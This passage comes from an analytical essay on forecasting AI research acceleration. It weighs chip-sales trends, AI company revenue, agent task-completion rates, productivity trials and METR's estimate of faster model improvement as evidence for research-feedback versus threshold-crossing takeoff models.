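The modeller still needs an estimate of m today, because today's value determines how much of the speed-up is yet to come. If m is already 2 in the example and still ends at 4, the same measured growth gives 4 years instead of 3.1. Evidence that m is higher today would probably also raise the modeller's estimate of its final value, which would bring the date forward again.

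The uplift m must also cover the growth of effective compute as a whole. If AI had made only the algorithmic part of METR's January 2026 growth rate 1.3 times as high, m would be 1.17. A trend fitted over several years includes the average uplift for those years. If m rose steadily from 1 to 1.3, that average is about 1.15, so dividing the trend by 1.3 removes too much.

METR's model avoids counting AI's existing contribution to research twice. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year and AI could already do 25% to 50% of research tasks. The fivefold rate includes the effect of that automation, so only further automation raises it. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.25, these assumptions imply that efficiency would have grown 3.9- to 4.5-fold a year without AI.

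Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. This helps with calibration, since a trend that ends in 2024 should contain hardly any research feedback. Such a trend does contain investment feedback, because investors responded to AI much earlier.

### Chip sales since the 2023 surge

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown roughly sixfold. Growth therefore fell from 0.78 to 0.40 OOMs a year. An investment loop that strengthened as AI improved should have raised growth over this period, because AI became far more capable.

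The lower rate is still much faster than Davidson expected. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on chips and FLOP per dollar each double about every three years just after wake-up, so the computing power sold grows by 0.2 OOMs a year, or 1.6-fold. Actual growth is now 0.4 OOMs a year. A modeller who puts today's chip growth into the model should therefore treat wake-up as having already happened. Otherwise the model will add investors' response to AI progress to a growth rate that already includes it.

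The choice of years matters too. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. After five years, a forecast based on 3.3-fold growth predicts four times as much computing power as one based on 2.5-fold growth, mostly because it assumes that a one-time surge will continue.

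The growth in training compute includes another temporary gain. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share of that supply has to double every year. If a threshold-crossing model extends fivefold growth into the 2030s, its projected training runs would soon require more chips than exist.

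### Revenue and the money for more chips

AI revenue growth has been speeding up, unlike growth in chip sales. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Much of this acceleration could happen without a rise in either main company's growth rate. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI's grows 3.5-fold every year and Anthropic's tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in a year that starts with Anthropic at a tenth of the total, and 6.8-fold if it starts at half. Because the faster overall growth reflects Anthropic's rising share of the total, it is weak evidence that the investment loop is accelerating.

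Anthropic's spending has grown more slowly than its revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, while its revenue grew tenfold. OpenAI's compute spending has grown threefold a year. AI companies and their investors bought chips in anticipation of revenue, and some of the revenue growth since then has helped justify those earlier purchases.

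Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres, was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If it does, they will have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Further growth would then depend more on lenders and shareholders, who can stop funding it if AI disappoints them.

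The slowdown in chip growth may not last. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

On balance, the data fit a loop that raised growth sharply in 2023 and has since sustained fast growth without accelerating it. For the next few years, the fixed 2.6-fold curve in METR's model describes this pattern about as well as an explicit investment loop would, and much better than GATE's immediate jump in spending. But the fixed curve would be too high if AI stopped earning enough to attract the necessary investment.

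### From finished tasks to faster research

The most detailed company figures on research feedback come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which estimates how often AI agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

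Results vary widely by task, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs trained models.

A doubled success rate does not mean that research goes twice as fast. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and the researcher has to do it by hand whenever the agent fails. The average time per task then depends on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its work:

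| Agent's success rate | One hour to instruct and check | 15 minutes to instruct and check |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3.3 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 46% | 2.6 hours | 1.9 hours |

With an hour of overhead, delegation wastes time at the lower success rate and saves 13% of the time at the higher one. If such tasks fill 40% of the working week, the higher rate makes researchers about 5% more productive overall with an hour of overhead, or 18% with 15 minutes. The true gain could be larger, because researchers can run several agents at once and take on work they would otherwise have skipped.

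They clearly do run many agents. In October, agents at OpenAI worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's day. This measures effort rather than results. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

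OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what agents were worth to them. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If that is the break-even point, 60 people with agents do the work of 100 without them, which multiplies research labour by about 1.7. In METR's simple model, with α at 0.25, this would speed up algorithmic progress by only 14%.

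Controlled trials measure how long tasks take instead of relying on such opinions. In 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports. Newer trials face another difficulty, because developers who depend on AI may refuse to work without it.

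Surveys show the same upward trend as OpenAI's task data, with the same weakness. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. They reported a larger effect on speed, with a median of threefold, but METR expects that figure to overstate the change in value. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, and criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions.

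Kwa estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, using an eightfold increase in the code Anthropic produced rather than researchers' opinions. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time, so a standard production function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. This assumes that the extra code is as good as the old code. When code is easier to produce, people may write much more of it for less important purposes, which would make the true uplift lower. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

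### What would distinguish the two structures

All of these figures measure what goes into research. A better test looks at what comes out and subtracts the part that spending explains:

unexplained growth = growth of effective compute − growth of physical compute

If unexplained growth stays on its old trend while AI does more and more of the research, a threshold-crossing model is good enough. If the trend bends upwards, that is evidence for research feedback.

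Physical compute has to include the chips that run experiments and agents, or growth from extra spending will look like feedback. Agents are now a significant cost. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The supply of AI researchers can therefore keep accelerating even if chip sales do not.

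METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to this test. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that the AI Futures Project uses. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

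The size of the bend is much less certain than its direction. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give accelerations from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. Including models from all developers gives 1.4-fold, and if AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be 1.3-fold. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. That interpretation is hard to defend when the unreleased models are included.

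Reasoning models and reinforcement learning can cause a bend in the trend without research feedback, just as they can cause the faster growth of time horizons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI could do very little research. WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. Companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like that, which suggests the new training methods caused much of the improvement elsewhere.

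METR's comparison period falls almost entirely after the 2024 acceleration, so its baseline already includes reasoning models and some help from AI. The 1.7 figure is therefore closer to the ratio m(E)/m(E₀) than to m itself. A modeller who starts from Anthropic's current pace should set the ratio to 1 now and model only further increases.

Several other observations would help to separate the structures:

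| Observation | Threshold-crossing | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a larger share of research | Unexplained growth stays on trend | Unexplained growth speeds up |
| Some companies have much better internal agents | They progress at the same pace as before | They pull ahead |
| A company restricts its own use of AI | Progress hardly changes | Progress slows |
| AI revenue is far above or below expectations | Chip purchases follow their old path | Chip purchases speed up or slow down |

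The second row may already favour feedback, because the acceleration looks larger at Anthropic than across all developers. But METR suggests this difference could instead arise because benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Growth that stays on trend would be weaker evidence about feedback than growth that departs from the trend. In METR's simple model, automating half of all research makes effective compute grow only 12% faster, which is too small a change to detect with an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8. If growth were still on trend at 50% automation, that would count against the strong early help from automation in the Full Takeoff Model, but Kwa's version of feedback predicts it.

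The next useful evidence on investment feedback will be chip sales once they include Nvidia's Rubin chips. If sales growth rises well above 2.5-fold a year, the recent slowdown was partly a lull, and modellers should let spending respond to AI progress. If growth stays near 2.5-fold while revenue keeps accelerating, supply or finance is limiting investment feedback, and a fixed curve for chips is the better choice even in a model with strong research feedback.
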